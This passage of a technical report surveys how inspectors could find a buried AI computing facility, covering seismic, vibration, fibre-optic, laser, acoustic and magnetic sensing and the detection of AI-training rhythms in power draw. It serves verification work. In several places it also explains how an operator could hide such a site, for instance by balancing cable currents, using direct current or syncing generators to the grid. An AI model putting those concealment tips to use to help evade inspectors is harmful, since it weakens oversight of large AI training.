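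- In Texas, it looked for the 5 m tunnel of the Superconducting Super Collider, an unfinished particle accelerator, 55 to 60 m down near a boundary between chalk and more conductive shale. A run in 1995 gave the depth rather precisely, but the first analysis of a later run was less encouraging.

One tunnel was 10 diameters deep and the other 11 to 12, deeper than even the claimed improvement would reach. The void alone would have caused a disturbance of about half a per cent. Rails or pipes left in the Alaskan mine could have added to the signal. The company also knew where both tunnels were. Happer and colleagues wondered whether the Alaskan image showed anything more than the resolution of the method, and wanted the algorithm tried on simulated data first.

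The detectors stood 4 m apart, and Happer and colleagues thought covering a whole suspect area at that spacing would be prohibitive. The 200 m square above the reference facility would need about 2,600 positions, and a square kilometre about 63,000. They also found the method unreliable wherever there was groundwater.

### Seismic echoes and surface waves

In a seismic survey, a falling weight, a vibrating truck or a small explosion sends waves into the ground, and a line of geophones records them. Almost none of the energy crosses from rock into air, so a large void reflects strongly. A small void scatters the wave in all directions, which produces a hyperbola like the one in a radar image.

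The detail a seismic survey can resolve depends on the wavelength, which is the wave's speed divided by its frequency. Happer and colleagues use speeds of about 500 m/s in soil and 5,000 m/s in solid rock, and a maximum useful frequency of about 250 Hz. The shortest useful wavelengths are therefore about 2 m in soil and 20 m in rock. A tunnel 2 m wide is one wavelength across in soil but a tenth of a wavelength across in rock, so its echo will be faint in rock.

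A reference hall 20 m wide is about one wavelength across in granite. An echo from its roof travels 285 m in 57 milliseconds. Happer and colleagues assume that near-surface ground reduces a wave's amplitude to 37% of its previous value every 3 to 10 wavelengths. The echo travels 14 wavelengths, so it keeps between 1% and 22% of its amplitude after absorption. Sensitive geophones and repeated shots could probably recover the echo at a quiet site.

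Telling the halls apart is harder. Most of an unprocessed echo from that depth comes from a patch of reflector about 75 m across, and only 40 m of rock separates one hall from the next. The four halls would therefore look like one flat reflector, which might be mistaken for a nearly horizontal fracture zone. Further processing can sharpen the image if the survey uses a dense grid of shots and geophones.

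Tests over real rock tunnels are uncommon. *Tunnel Detection Using Seismic Methods* reports scattered waves that matched the position of the Moffat tunnels in the Colorado mountains.

Surface waves travel along the top of the ground and respond to it down to a depth of around half a wavelength. Analysts can measure their speed at many frequencies to work out how the ground's stiffness changes with depth, or look for backscatter, the part of the wave that a void sends back towards the source. The Texas comparison concluded that the stiffness method was unsuitable in most realistic field conditions. Backscatter has a better record over shallow tunnels. The Kansas Geological Survey (2003) used it to detect a tunnel 35 feet (10.7 m) down at Otay Mesa, on California's border with Mexico.

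Neither approach suits the reference facility, because sensing granite at a depth of 150 m would take a surface wave about 300 m long, which is 15 times the size of a hall.

Full-waveform inversion uses the entire recording instead of selected echoes. A computer simulates the waves in a model of the ground, compares them with the recorded ones, and adjusts the model until the two match. The Texas team found the method promising in simulations but did not test it in the field. Others have tested it at Yuma Proving Ground, an Army test site in Arizona. Wang, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Tunnel detection at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, USA*, applied a two-dimensional version to a known wood-framed tunnel 10 m deep, and masked parts of the image to reduce false features. Smith, Borisov and colleagues then applied a three-dimensional version to a known tunnel at the same depth. Borisov,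 Smith and colleagues ran a similar test over an existing tunnel and, in *Multi-component 3D elastic full waveform inversion using surface and body waves*, describe the method's reach as the first tens of metres.

### Surveys between boreholes

Boreholes let a team place instruments at the depth of the target. In a cross-borehole survey, the team lowers a source down one hole and receivers down another, and records the waves that pass between them at many depths. If a void lies in their path, the waves arrive weaker.

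The shadow fades because waves bend around the void and meet behind it. Its length is roughly the square of the void's height divided by the wavelength. At 10 kHz the wavelength in rock is 0.5 m, so a tunnel 2 m high casts a shadow about 8 m long, and the holes can be at most about 20 m apart. At 2 kHz the wavelength is 2.5 m, but a hall 15 m high still casts a 90 m shadow, which allows holes about 100 m apart.

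An alternative is to time the waves, which works better with radio waves than seismic ones. A seismic wave has to go around the void. For a 2 m tunnel midway between holes 20 m apart, the detour lengthens the path by 0.5%, which ordinary variation in the rock can easily hide. A radio wave goes straight through the void and travels about 2.4 times as fast in air as in granite, so it takes about 6% less time to arrive. Radio waves don't reach as far, though, and 100 m of granite with a resistivity of 1,000 ohm-metres absorbs 67 decibels.

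The holes are the main expense. Guarding 10 km of border against 2 m tunnels at this spacing takes about 500 holes, each deeper than any tunnel the builders might dig. For the reference facility, a 100 m grid over a suspect square kilometre takes 121 holes 165 m deep, or 20 km of drilling. The grid puts four or more holes inside the 200 m square, and the halls occupy 40% of that square, so some of the holes would probably break into a hall.

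### Tests on border and prison tunnels

The Army and its contractors have published the most informative trials. In *Detecting clandestine tunnels using near-surface seismic techniques* (2015), Sloan, Peterie and colleagues looked for both scattered seismic waves and backscattered surface waves. A falling weight generated the waves, and a vehicle towed 24 pairs of geophones along the ground to record them.

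The first target was a purpose-built tunnel in the Arizona desert, 1.2 m wide and 1.5 m high, with its roof 9.1 m below the surface. Two survey lines placed it within about a metre of its true position and gave depths of 10 and 9.4 m. The wavelength at 100 Hz was about 6.7 m, several times the tunnel's width, so scattered waves can reveal objects much smaller than the usual resolution limit. The stiffness method failed even though conditions were close to ideal, with dry soil and hardly any traffic.

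The second was the tunnel through which 488 prisoners escaped from Sarposa Prison in Kandahar, Afghanistan, in 2011. It was about 1 m wide and 1 m high. Analysts who did not know its location found it on the single survey line available and estimated its depth at 4.5 m. The measured depth was 3.9 m.

The third search took place at an undisclosed site in Afghanistan, where nobody knew of a tunnel. The team picked a spot on a 73 m line, and excavation revealed a tunnel 6.2 m deep within 1 m of that spot. Sloan and colleagues believe this was the first previously unknown tunnel found by surface geophysics and confirmed by digging. They admit that one of the two signals was weak and might not have stood out on a longer line.

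None of the surveys led to a wasted excavation. But the lines total only about 440 m, and a method that averaged as many as seven false alarms per kilometre could produce none over that distance by chance. Sloan and colleagues expect longer lines to produce more anomalies, especially in old river deposits with lenses of gravel and clay.

The table compares the tests. "Size" is the average of width and height.

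| Tunnel | Size | Depth | Depth ÷ size | Method | Did the analysts know the location? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamabad, shallow | 0.8 m | 0.9–1.4 m | 1–2 | Radar | Yes |
| Islamabad, two deeper tunnels | Slightly under 0.8 m | 1.5 and 2 m | 2–3 | Radar, no clear echo | Yes |
| Sarposa Prison | 1 m | 3.9 m | 4 | Seismic | No |
| Afghanistan, undisclosed | Not published | 6.2 m | Unknown | Seismic | No |
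| Arizona | 1.35 m | 9.1 m | 7 | Seismic | Yes |
| Alaskan mine | 2.5 m | 25 m | 10 | Induction | Yes |
| Super Collider | 5 m | 55–60 m | 11–12 | Induction | Yes |

The U.S. Army's fielded system is Rapid Reaction Tunnel Detection (R2TD), which the Army's *R2TD* describes as a suite of tools. Shephard Media's *US Army's R2TD detects deeper tunnels* reports that it combines radar, induction, acoustic and seismic sensors, and that a soldier can carry it or mount it in a vehicle. The Army seems to have published no detection or false-alarm rates for it, and no trial results from 2025 or 2026.

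Rates from real borders are also missing. Sloan and colleagues count more than 170 drug-smuggling tunnels found under the US-Mexico border since 1990 and more than 30 tunnels found during the 2014 Gaza war, but the number missed is unknown. No public trial of the sensors used around Gaza seems to give either rate. In Korea, searchers used cross-borehole radio surveys mostly to locate tunnels that defectors had already reported.

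### The reference halls and the three-diameter rule

A reference hall has the same cross-section as a round tunnel 19.5 m in diameter, so by the prospectors' rule it is detectable to a depth of about 59 m, or three diameters. The halls' centres are at 150 m, or 7.7 diameters. A single round tunnel with the combined cross-section of all four halls would be detectable only to 117 m. The current-flow formula, adjusted for the halls' short length, gives a disturbance of about 1% at the surface, compared with nearly 6% at the rule's depth limit.

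With the improvement that Advanced Power Technologies claimed, the depth limit for detecting a single hall would be between 117 and 176 m. If detection at ten diameters is possible wherever the granite is uniform, as the Alaskan trial suggests, the limit would be 195 m and the halls would be within it. But an inspector should not count on this, because the trial used a known tunnel that may have been filled with metal, and no repeat has been made public. A seismic reflection survey has a better chance of finding the halls at this depth.

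The access tunnel is much easier to detect. It is 8 m wide, so the rule gives a depth limit of about 24 m. If the tunnel slopes down at one in ten, its first 240 m are above that depth, and a few survey lines across the ground behind a suspected entrance should cross it. In dry granite, radar would work there as well.

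## Listening for machinery through the ground

Machinery in a working underground facility shakes the ground, so a searcher can record the vibrations with geophones planted above it, without the hammer, truck or explosion that a seismic survey otherwise needs. Happer and colleagues rated this passive sensing promising and thought searchers could do it covertly.

### Why machines produce narrow lines

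Every rotor is slightly unbalanced, so its heavy side pushes on the bearings once per turn. The push passes through the frame and floor into the rock, which vibrates at the shaft rate, the number of turns per second. A common type of motor turns just under 30 times a second on a 60 Hz electricity supply and just under 25 times on a 50 Hz supply. The vibration appears as a tall, narrow line on a spectrum, a graph of vibration strength against frequency.

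Fans and pumps add a line to the spectrum at the blade rate, which is the shaft rate times the number of blades, because each passing blade gives the air or water a small push. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (Bray and Dominici, 2026) describes consultants who found a 118 Hz tone in broadcast audio of a data centre in North Dakota and inferred a fan with six blades turning at about 1,180 revolutions a minute. The compressors in chillers produce similar lines. In a diesel generator, each cylinder fires once every two turns, so a 16-cylinder engine at 1,800 revolutions a minute fires 240 times a second.

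Transformers have no moving parts, but they hum because their steel cores change length very slightly when magnetised, whichever way the magnetic field points. The field peaks twice in each mains cycle, so the hum is strongest at twice the mains frequency, which is 120 Hz in North America and 100 Hz in most other places. Weaker tones occur at multiples of that frequency.

The lines drift a little because motors slow under load and the mains frequency varies. In Hamburg, researchers recorded the 200 Hz hum of a transformer house and found that its variations closely followed those of the mains. The mains frequency varies in step across a connected grid, so a transformer hum that drifts differently would suggest a site that generates its own power.

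### The speed of the ground

Happer and colleagues estimate how fast the ground moves at a distance of R metres from a vibrating machine. With the absorption term written out, their formula for the speed v in micrometres per second is

v = 2.5 × (100 ÷ R) × √(εP) × e^(−πR ÷ Qλ)

Here P is the power of the machine's vibration in watts, and ε is the coupling efficiency, the share of that power that enters the ground. λ is the wavelength, and Q is the quality factor, which is higher in ground that absorbs less. The near-surface absorption described for seismic echoes corresponds to a Q of 10 to 30. After Q wavelengths, absorption reduces the motion to about 4%.

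One watt coupled into soil therefore moves the ground 100 m away at 2.5 micrometres per second, ignoring absorption. In granite, which is stiffer, the same power gives only about 1 micrometre per second, but the surface roughly doubles the motion of a wave arriving from below, so 2.5 is still a reasonable estimate for a geophone on granite.

A geophone directly above the reference facility is 150 m from the centres of the halls. With one watt coupled, the formula gives 1.7 micrometres per second at that point and 0.25 at 1 km, ignoring absorption. The table includes absorption, using a wave speed of 5,000 m/s and the full range of Q.

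| Line, with one watt coupled | Ground speed at 150 m (micrometres per second) | Ground speed at 1 km (micrometres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 Hz (shaft rate) | 1.3–1.5 | 0.04–0.13 |
| 120 Hz (blade rate or transformer) | 0.5–1.1 | 0.0001–0.02 |

Low frequencies travel farther. For the highest frequencies of interest, around 250 Hz, Happer and colleagues say a sensor must be within 20 to 60 m of the source in soil and 200 to 600 m in rock. At those distances, which are 10 to 30 wavelengths, absorption leaves 4% of the motion.

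### Background noise and long averages

A geophone has internal noise of −50 decibels on the scale that Happer and colleagues use, or 0.003 micrometres per second in a band 1 Hz wide. They give a range of −40 to −80 decibels for ground noise, or 0.01 to 0.0001 micrometres per second in the same band. The geophone is therefore noisier than the ground at the quietest sites.

Towns can be much noisier than the top of that range. *Environmental Noise Challenges for the Einstein Telescope* (Di Giovanni, 2026) describes two reference curves that J. Peterson derived in the early 1990s from seismic stations around the world, one for very quiet sites and one for very noisy ones. At 10 Hz, the noisy curve corresponds to about 0.4 micrometres per second in a 1 Hz band, forty times Happer and colleagues' high-noise figure.

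Noise is spread over all frequencies, while a machine's line occupies a very narrow band, so analyzing a narrower band removes noise and keeps the signal. A recording of T seconds can separate frequencies 1/T Hz apart, so ten seconds gives bands 0.1 Hz wide and cuts the noise in each by a factor of √10, or 3.2. A single one-hour recording would cut it by a factor of 60, but only if the machine held its speed to about one part in 100,000, which ordinary motors don't.

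Analysts therefore divide the hour into 360 ten-second pieces, calculate a spectrum for each and average them. The average noise level stays the same, but its random scatter falls by a factor of √360, or 19, so weaker lines become visible. The table gives the weakest line that would rise above the average noise by five times the scatter.

| Site | Noise in a 1 Hz band (micrometres per second) | Weakest line visible after an hour (micrometres per second) |
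|---|---|---|
| Quiet, limited by the geophone | 0.003 | 0.0005 |
| Noisy, by Happer and colleagues' range | 0.01 | 0.0016 |
| Very noisy, by Peterson's curve at 10 Hz | 0.4 | 0.07 |

If the reference facility coupled one watt into the ground at 30 Hz, it would be easy to detect from directly above, even in a town. At 1 km, the 30 Hz line would still be at least twenty times the detection threshold at the noisy site, but it might not be detectable in a town.

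Averaging works badly for machines that switch on and off, because it weakens their spectral lines. *Characterization of the Virgo Seismic Environment* (2011), a study of vibration at a gravitational-wave detector in Italy, describes searching for such lines by eye in plots of frequency against time.

### How much power enters the rock

Coupling efficiency is the least certain term in the formula, and Happer and colleagues say the general problem of coupling is beyond the scope of their study. A rough calculation suggests that one watt is far too high for a single well-maintained machine.

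Suppose a pump with a one-tonne rotor, balanced to an ordinary industrial standard, shakes the floor at 30 Hz with a force of about 1 kilonewton. By the standard formula for an oscillating force inside a solid, only about 14 millionths of a watt escapes into granite, because granite is so stiff that the force hardly moves it. Sending a full watt into the rock at this frequency would take a force of about 260 kilonewtons, the weight of a loaded lorry.

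Ground speed depends on the square root of the power, so this pump would move the surface above the reference facility at about 0.005 micrometres per second instead of 1.3 to 1.5. After an hour's averaging, that is three times the threshold at the noisy site and ten times that at the quiet one, but far too weak to detect in a town. At 1 km, the pump's line would be at or below the quiet site's threshold. A hundred such pumps would produce ten times the motion, spread over a narrow cluster of lines. A worn or badly mounted pump could shake the rock much harder than a good one.

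Happer and colleagues report ground motions of "several microns" 50 m above a tunnel-boring machine running at 1 MW. If that means a displacement of 3 micrometres at 10 Hz, the ground speed was about 190 micrometres per second and the machine transferred about 1.4 kW, or 0.14% of its power, into the ground. If it means a speed of 3 micrometres per second, the machine transferred less than a watt. The first reading seems more likely because the scale of the published recording extends past 100 micrometres per second.

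On the first reading, the boring machine would move the ground about ten thousand times as fast as the pump at the same distance. At 1 km the motion would be at least 5 micrometres per second, while the total noise between 10 and 100 Hz at the noisy site is about 0.1 micrometres per second. Builders would probably blast halls as wide as those of the reference facility instead of boring them, and a blast is even easier to detect and has a sharp start.

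### Locating the source

Happer and colleagues say that locating a source takes at least three sensors. A blast reaches each sensor at a different time, and the differences give the blast's position if the wave speed is known. A steady hum has no distinct arrival time, but analysts can compare its phase at different sensors. Because phase repeats every wavelength, several positions may fit.

Researchers can also locate a machine by comparing how strongly it shakes different sensors. *Seismo-acoustic Characteristics of HFIR Cooling Tower Fans and Pumps* (Chai, Maceira and Marcillo, 2021) describes recordings from 24 sensors placed around the cooling tower of a research reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The researchers divided the area into 1 m squares and calculated how strongly a pump in each square would shake each sensor. The squares that best fitted the recordings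 formed a region that included the real pump.

Resolution is usually about one wavelength, which in rock is 20 to 50 m at 100 to 250 Hz but about 170 m at 30 Hz, nearly the width of the whole reference facility. Vibrations at shaft rotation rates could therefore locate the site without distinguishing its halls.

Depth is harder to measure than horizontal position. A wave from a source 150 m down takes 30 milliseconds to reach a sensor directly above and 42 milliseconds to reach one that is 150 m to the side. If the first sensor sits on 5 m of soil, in which waves travel at about a tenth of their speed in rock, the soil delays the wave by 9 milliseconds and reduces the difference between the two arrival times from 12 milliseconds to 3. Happer and colleagues therefore recommend placing many sensors all around the source.

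For the highest frequencies, the recommended geophone spacing in rock is less than 400 to 1,200 m. Covering a suspect square kilometre at 400 m spacing takes about a dozen geophones, a network similar to those test-ban inspectors use to listen for aftershocks. The 100 km by 100 km search region would need about 7,000 geophones at 1,200 m spacing and 63,000 at 400 m.

### Fibre-optic cables

A fibre-optic cable can replace a long line of geophones. In distributed acoustic sensing, an instrument at one end sends laser pulses down the fibre, and tiny irregularities in the glass scatter some of the light back. When a vibration stretches part of the fibre, the phase of the light returning from that part changes. The return time shows where the stretch occurred. Each reading averages the stretch over a length of fibre called the gauge length, typically about 10 m.

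Rading, Badaracco and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Acoustic Sensing for Environmental Monitoring, and Newtonian Noise Mitigation*, compared fibre with ordinary seismometers in Hamburg during an earthquake and while a truck was used to shake the ground. The correlation between their measurements was above 0.8 from 3 to 20 Hz. Both signals were strong, so the result is weaker evidence that fibre can detect faint hums.

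The fibre's fractional stretch equals the speed of the ground's motion divided by the wave speed. Waves travel faster in granite than in soil, so fibre in granite responds about a tenth as strongly to the same motion. A wave that moves granite at 0.25 micrometres per second stretches a 10 m section of fibre by half a nanometre. Fibre laid flat directly above a deep source would respond even less, because the wave reaches neighbouring points at almost the same time and hardly stretches the fibre between them.

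The most useful trial took place on the same Hamburg campus and is described in *Distributed Acoustic Fiber Sensing for Research Campuses and Large Scientific Infrastructures* (2025). Bölt, Cristiano and colleagues recorded along 12 km of fibre, part of it inside the tunnel of an X-ray laser. They detected cooling pumps, loudspeaker announcements and a bus crossing a manhole cover about 10 m above the tunnel. They could detect a 47.5 Hz hum from helium compressors over several hundred metres.

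A 5.2 Hz tone appeared along more than 3 km of fibre on several days. It came from a helium compressor built in 1965. The team could not locate the compressor with this network because the fibre ran in essentially a single line and had uneven contact with the ground. A larger network located it later. The fibre's own noise also rose about tenfold between 250 m and 2.9 km along the cable.

Fibre already in the ground could save an inspector a lot of work, but the owner of a hidden site would have to allow access to the fibre. An inspector could instead lay new cable in a loop around a suspect hill.

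### Laser vibrometry

A laser vibrometer measures vibration from a distance by shining a laser at a surface and comparing the returning light with the light it sent out. If the surface moves towards the laser at 1 micrometre per second, the frequency of the returning light rises by about 2 Hz, out of 280 trillion Hz for a common type of infrared laser.

Air turbulence bends and delays the beam, and this noise usually swamps the signal from bare ground. Happer and colleagues put the noise at 30 decibels above a geophone's in the best conditions and 50 to 60 decibels above it on a turbulent day. At 50 decibels, the ground must move about 300 times faster for the laser to detect it than for a geophone to detect it. Happer and colleagues considered ordinary laser vibrometry of the ground impractical beyond a fraction of a kilometre.

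The contractor Litton tested a laser over the 1 MW tunnel-boring machine and clearly detected the machine through 50 m of ground. The results seemed to agree with geophone recordings. Litton also measured an exhaust stack that served underground generators, and argued from both trials that drones or satellites could do the same for some targets. Happer and colleagues thought well of the work, but said that detecting anything quieter would take more sensitive lasers.

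A laser with noise of 1 micrometre per second in a 1 Hz band, the level Litton hoped to beat, could detect a vibration line of about 0.16 micrometres per second in an hour. That is sensitive enough to detect one watt coupled into the ground 150 m down, but detecting the single pump would take about thirty times more sensitivity. Vents, transformers and exposed water pipes are better targets, since Happer and colleagues expect them to vibrate at around 1 micrometre per second.

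Small mirrors on the ground improve the result. In one test from 200 m away, researchers used a pair of mirrors, one fixed to the ground and one isolated from its vibrations, so that turbulence affected both beams alike. The noise fell to 15 decibels above a geophone's on a calm night and about 30 decibels above it in high turbulence. Anyone who can place mirrors can also place geophones, which are more sensitive but need power.

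### Microphones near the vents

Fans also make noise in the air, and rock does not block the sound that travels up a ventilation shaft. Bray and Dominici cite a rule for cooling towers in which the sound power, weighted for human hearing, is about 86 decibels plus ten times the logarithm of the fan horsepower. If the reference facility needs 2 MW of fans to push its exhaust out, the rule gives 120 decibels. Spreading would reduce this to about 52 decibels at 1 km, well above a quiet rural night. Silencers, or fans placed deep in the shaft, could greatly reduce the noise. Nobody has tested the rule against measurements at large data centres.

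Infrasound microphones record pressure waves below 20 Hz, the usual lower limit of hearing. Air absorbs these waves very little. The microphones pick up the slow blade rates of large fans, but wind produces noise in the same band.

### Recordings of working plants

Oak Ridge's 85 MW reactor is a good comparison for a computing site because it has to shed nearly as much heat as the reference facility. Chai and colleagues recorded its four cooling fans and three main cooling pumps while operators ran them separately at known speeds. All the sensors detected the pumps, the farthest at 120 m. The fans shook the ground harder at higher speeds, and two fans running together produced the sum of their separate signals.

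The pumps produced mostly a broad band of noise from 5 to 50 Hz instead of narrow lines, so averaging would help less than the calculation above assumes. The same fan at the same speed also produced quite different spectra at different sensors, which makes it harder to recognise a machine from its spectrum.

The reactor's power level is also detectable. *The local seismoacoustic wavefield of a research nuclear reactor* reports a 21.4 Hz tone and its multiples, which appeared in both ground and air as the reactor reached 90% of full power. *Monitoring Operational States of a Nuclear Reactor* describes software that estimates the power level from a single station about 50 m away, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Seismic feeling it out* reports 98% accuracy in determining whether the reactor was on. The researchers could compare their recordings with the operator's records. Without those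 records, an inspector at an undeclared site could at best detect a change in load, not its size.

Industrial hums have been recorded much farther away, but mostly at low frequencies and from machines on the surface. Marcillo and Maccarthy (2018), in *Detection and localization of low frequency industrial noise*, put the range at several tens of kilometres. Di Giovanni reports that gravitational-wave detectors in the United States and Italy clearly register wind farms several kilometres away.

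Vibration from a deep machine may not carry as far. Much of the vibration that travels along the surface is surface waves, which weaken exponentially with depth, and burying a source weakens the surface waves it generates by the same factor. By Di Giovanni's formula, a machine 150 m deep in granite generates surface waves about a fifth as strong at 5 Hz as it would at the surface, and 25,000 times weaker at 30 Hz.

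Hums are also common. Marcillo and MacCarthy (2020), in *Mapping seismic tonal noise in the contiguous United States*, searched a year of data from each of 1,732 stations for tones accompanied by multiples of their frequency. They found about 1.5 million, or 2.4 a day at each station, and attributed many of them to wind and hydroelectric power. Most of the hums a searcher investigated would come from turbines and farm pumps.

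Noise measurements at data centres are poor. Bray and Dominici found no peer-reviewed acoustic measurement of any named large US site. Reported levels, often from residents' own meters, range from 39 to over 70 decibels. The typical complaint is of a steady tone between about 70 and 140 Hz. In Virginia, Nelson Acoustical (2025) monitored homes near an Amazon data centre and could not separate its noise from traffic. At a Microsoft site in Australia, consultants measured generators at 75 to 77 decibels from 1 m away and 52 to 58 from 20 to 60 m, but noise from traffic and other industry masked the plant at the nearest homes.

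None of these recordings came from a buried computing site. The Hamburg fibre was inside the tunnel with the machinery, and the Oak Ridge machines stood at the surface, so neither trial measured how much of a pump's vibration gets through 150 m of rock. The operator of a data centre in a disused mine could measure this in a day by switching pumps on and off beneath a line of geophones.

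## Magnetic and electromagnetic detection of power supplies

The machines that shake the rock run on electric current, and every current produces a magnetic field. The reference facility draws 100 MW. A 132 kV supply delivers this over three conductors, or phases. If voltage and current rise and fall together (a power factor of 1), the current in each phase is

I = 100,000,000 ÷ (√3 × 132,000) = 437 A

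A single long wire with this current would produce a field of 0.2 × I ÷ r microteslas at a distance of r metres, or 0.9 microteslas at 100 m, compared with about 50 for the Earth's own field. But the currents in the three phases peak a third of a cycle apart and add up to zero at every moment, so their fields nearly cancel. The small remainder exists because the conductors are not all in the same place. For three cables in a triangle with their centres s metres apart, it is

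B = 0.245 × s × I ÷ r²

When the currents in a three-phase line are balanced, their magnetic fields largely cancel, and the remaining field falls with the square of the distance. The cancellation is less complete if the currents do not add up to zero, for instance because the loads on the three phases are uneven and some current returns through the earth. This return current spreads out kilometres deep, so near the line the unbalanced current produces a field like that of a single wire, which falls only in inverse proportion to distance.

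The table gives fields in picoteslas (trillionths of a tesla). It assumes the cables are 0.1 m apart and compares them with an ordinary overhead line that carries the same current on conductors 4 m apart.

| Source | Field at 100 m (picoteslas) | Field at 1 km (picoteslas) |
|---|---|---|
| Buried cable, 437 A, perfectly balanced | 1,100 | 11 |
| One ampere of unbalanced current | 2,000 | 200 |
| Overhead line, 437 A, perfectly balanced | 60,000 | 600 |

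Beyond about 54 m, one ampere of imbalance, less than a quarter of a per cent of the current, produces a stronger field than the other 437 A. An operator who wants to hide the cable should therefore balance the current first. Returning the stray current through the cables' metal sheaths would also cancel most of its field.

A sensitive magnetometer has noise of around 0.05 picoteslas in a band 1 Hz wide, so even the balanced cable is measurable at 1 km, but fields from the rest of the grid make it hard to distinguish. The overhead line in the table produces as strong a field from 7.5 km away as the buried cable does from 1 km, and wiring inside a typical house produces tens of thousands of picoteslas. Averaging over a long recording helps to pick out a pump, but it cannot separate these sources because every line on a connected grid runs at the same frequency. A searcher has to separate them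 by mapping where the field peaks.

Rock barely weakens the field. The skin depth formula gives 2.2 km for a 50 Hz field in granite of 1,000 ohm-metres, so 150 m of granite removes about 7% of the field. The same thickness of wet clay of 20 ohm-metres would remove less than 40%. Steel weakens the field far more because its skin depth at 50 Hz is only a millimetre or two. A thick steel pipe around all three cables would contain most of the balanced field, but it would not reduce the field of the unbalanced current unless the pipe carried that current back.

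### Mapping power lines from the air

Happer and colleagues heard a briefing on aircraft sensors that mapped large power grids by measuring, in three directions, the magnetic field of unbalanced currents. The sensors had the 0.05 picotesla noise level given above. They could reportedly detect power lines up to 40 km away and 100 m below ground and, from an altitude of 100 m, locate them to within 5 m.

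The depth claim is credible. An aircraft 100 m above the ground is 200 m from a cable buried 100 m down. At that distance, the reference facility's balanced cable would produce about 270 picoteslas, and each ampere of imbalance would add another 1,000. The 40 km claim probably applies to overhead lines in empty country. At 40 km, the return current in the earth cancels much of the field, leaving roughly 0.4 picoteslas per ampere of imbalance over granite. That is eight times the sensor noise but similar to the natural background from distant lightning. The balanced cable would produce less than 0.01 picoteslas at 40 km.

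The quoted noise level is also hard to reach in flight. Each of the three sensors picks up part of the Earth's steady field, and turning a sensor by a billionth of a radian changes its reading by 0.05 picoteslas. An aircraft vibrating at mains frequency will turn it by much more. Signals of hundreds of picoteslas can still be detected with vibration of a few millionths of a radian, so the method is more credible for cables within a few hundred metres of the aircraft than for distant ones.

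Unlike most of the methods so far, this one could cover a whole region. Flight lines 2 km apart over the 100 km by 100 km search region would total 5,000 km, which takes about 23 hours at 60 metres a second, and no cable would be more than 1 km from a flight line. In a desert with two known power lines, a third one running into a hillside would stand out, but a map of farmland would be full of legitimate cables. Happer and colleagues wanted the maps mainly to find the substations that feed a suspected site, which is a much narrower problem than searching a region.

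Once searchers know which power line supplies a site, they can attach small sensors to its cables, insulators or towers, or place them nearby. The line's field can power the sensors. The current shows when the site is busy, and distortions in the voltage and current waveforms give clues to the equipment on site, such as rectifiers, which turn alternating current into direct current. Happer and colleagues rated this approach promising at ranges of about 100 m.

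They also suggested two ways of monitoring a power line from 100 km or more. One would pick up radio noise from corona, the electrical discharge around high-voltage conductors, and the other would use radar to measure cable vibrations of 0.01 to 1 mm. Both suit overhead lines and would be of little use for buried cables. They warned that considerable work was needed to show that either method was feasible.

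### Fields from machinery and wiring

Machinery inside the halls acts as a magnetic dipole, like a small loop of current, and its field falls with the cube of distance. Happer and colleagues calculated that a dipole of 1 ampere-square-metre (one ampere around a loop of one square metre) produces a field of 0.0001 picoteslas at 1 km. They thought commercial induction coils could detect this in about 100 seconds. This would require a coil about 50 times quieter than the airborne sensor, and they acknowledged that natural magnetic noise was a bigger obstacle than the instrument.

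Real equipment has a much larger dipole. Suppose a set of copper bars delivers 2.5 MW at 415 V, with the phases 2 cm apart over a 20 m run. The current is about 3,500 A and the dipole about 2,400 ampere-square-metres. Its field would be 0.24 picoteslas at 1 km and about 70 picoteslas at the surface, 150 m above. The facility would need about 40 such runs, whose fields would partly cancel. One ampere of imbalance in the supply cable would still be easier to detect at 1 km.

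Happer and colleagues rated this passive approach uncertain and wanted the fields around ordinary machines measured first. They proposed filtering out natural noise by measuring only the vertical part of the field, or only fields that rotate as a motor's does. Neither method would remove the fields of nearby power lines, which can also be vertical or rotating. Motors on variable-speed drives are more promising targets because they run at frequencies different from the grid's.

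### Steel and direct current

Investigators can also use a magnetometer to search for the site's steel, even when the power is off. Happer and colleagues called this search "especially unpromising" because the natural magnetic variation in the rock is so large.

By a rough calculation, if the lining, racks and machinery of the reference facility contain 3,000 tonnes of steel, with a typical magnetic moment of 100 to 1,000 ampere-square-metres per tonne, they would change the field at the surface by about 10 to 90 nanoteslas. An ordinary magnetometer can measure that easily. But a block of granite 200 m on a side with an extra 0.1% of magnetite, a magnetic mineral common in granite, has a dipole moment in the middle of the range for the steel. A magnetic survey of one suspect hill could therefore add to other evidence but would prove little by itself. A survey works better near an entrance,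 where a 20-tonne steel door 20 m away would change the field by at least 50 nanoteslas.

An operator could avoid a mains-frequency field by supplying the site with direct current. Delivering 100 MW at 300 kV between two conductors takes 333 A. With the two cables 0.1 m apart, the steady field is about 0.7 nanoteslas at 100 m, far less than the variations caused by geology and less than the Earth's field usually changes in a day, which is tens of nanoteslas. A surveyor walking over a cable 1.5 m down, with the magnetometer 1 m above the ground, would measure about 1,000 nanoteslas from the cable. A walking survey across the likely route could therefore find a direct-current cable that aerial mapping would miss. The operator would also need a large converter where the cable joins the grid.

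### Generating power on site

Generators inside the mountain would remove the need for a supply cable, but they would require the fuel supply and exhaust described earlier. They would also make the wiring inside the halls easier to detect. As with transformer hum, an isolated plant's frequency drifts away from the grid's, and a 100-second recording can separate the two if they differ by 0.02 Hz. The 70-picotesla field above a single set of copper bars would then be measured against natural noise instead of the whole grid's field, and a team on the hill could detect it. The operator could prevent this by making the generators follow the grid's frequency, which can be measured at any wall socket.

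A gas pipeline may also be easy to detect magnetically. Its steel is magnetic, and many pipelines carry a current of a few amperes to protect against corrosion. This current returns through the earth, so its field weakens slowly with distance.

### The rhythm of AI training

Finding a large electrical load does not show what it is used for, but changes in its current could help identify the training of a large AI model, which makes thousands of chips work in step. The chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, repeating the cycle about once a second. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled these fluctuations to study their effect on power grids. In their model, the high-power phase lasts 55 to 80% of each cycle, and the draw then falls by about 30%. If the reference facility's computers draw 75 MW, its load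 would swing by about 22 MW.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a power meter at the edge of a site could pick out this rhythm. Their detector works in three steps:

- It cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and calculates the spectrum of each.
- It looks for a line between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz that stands out from the other frequencies in that band.
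- It follows the line from piece to piece, allowing it to drift slowly but penalising jumps.

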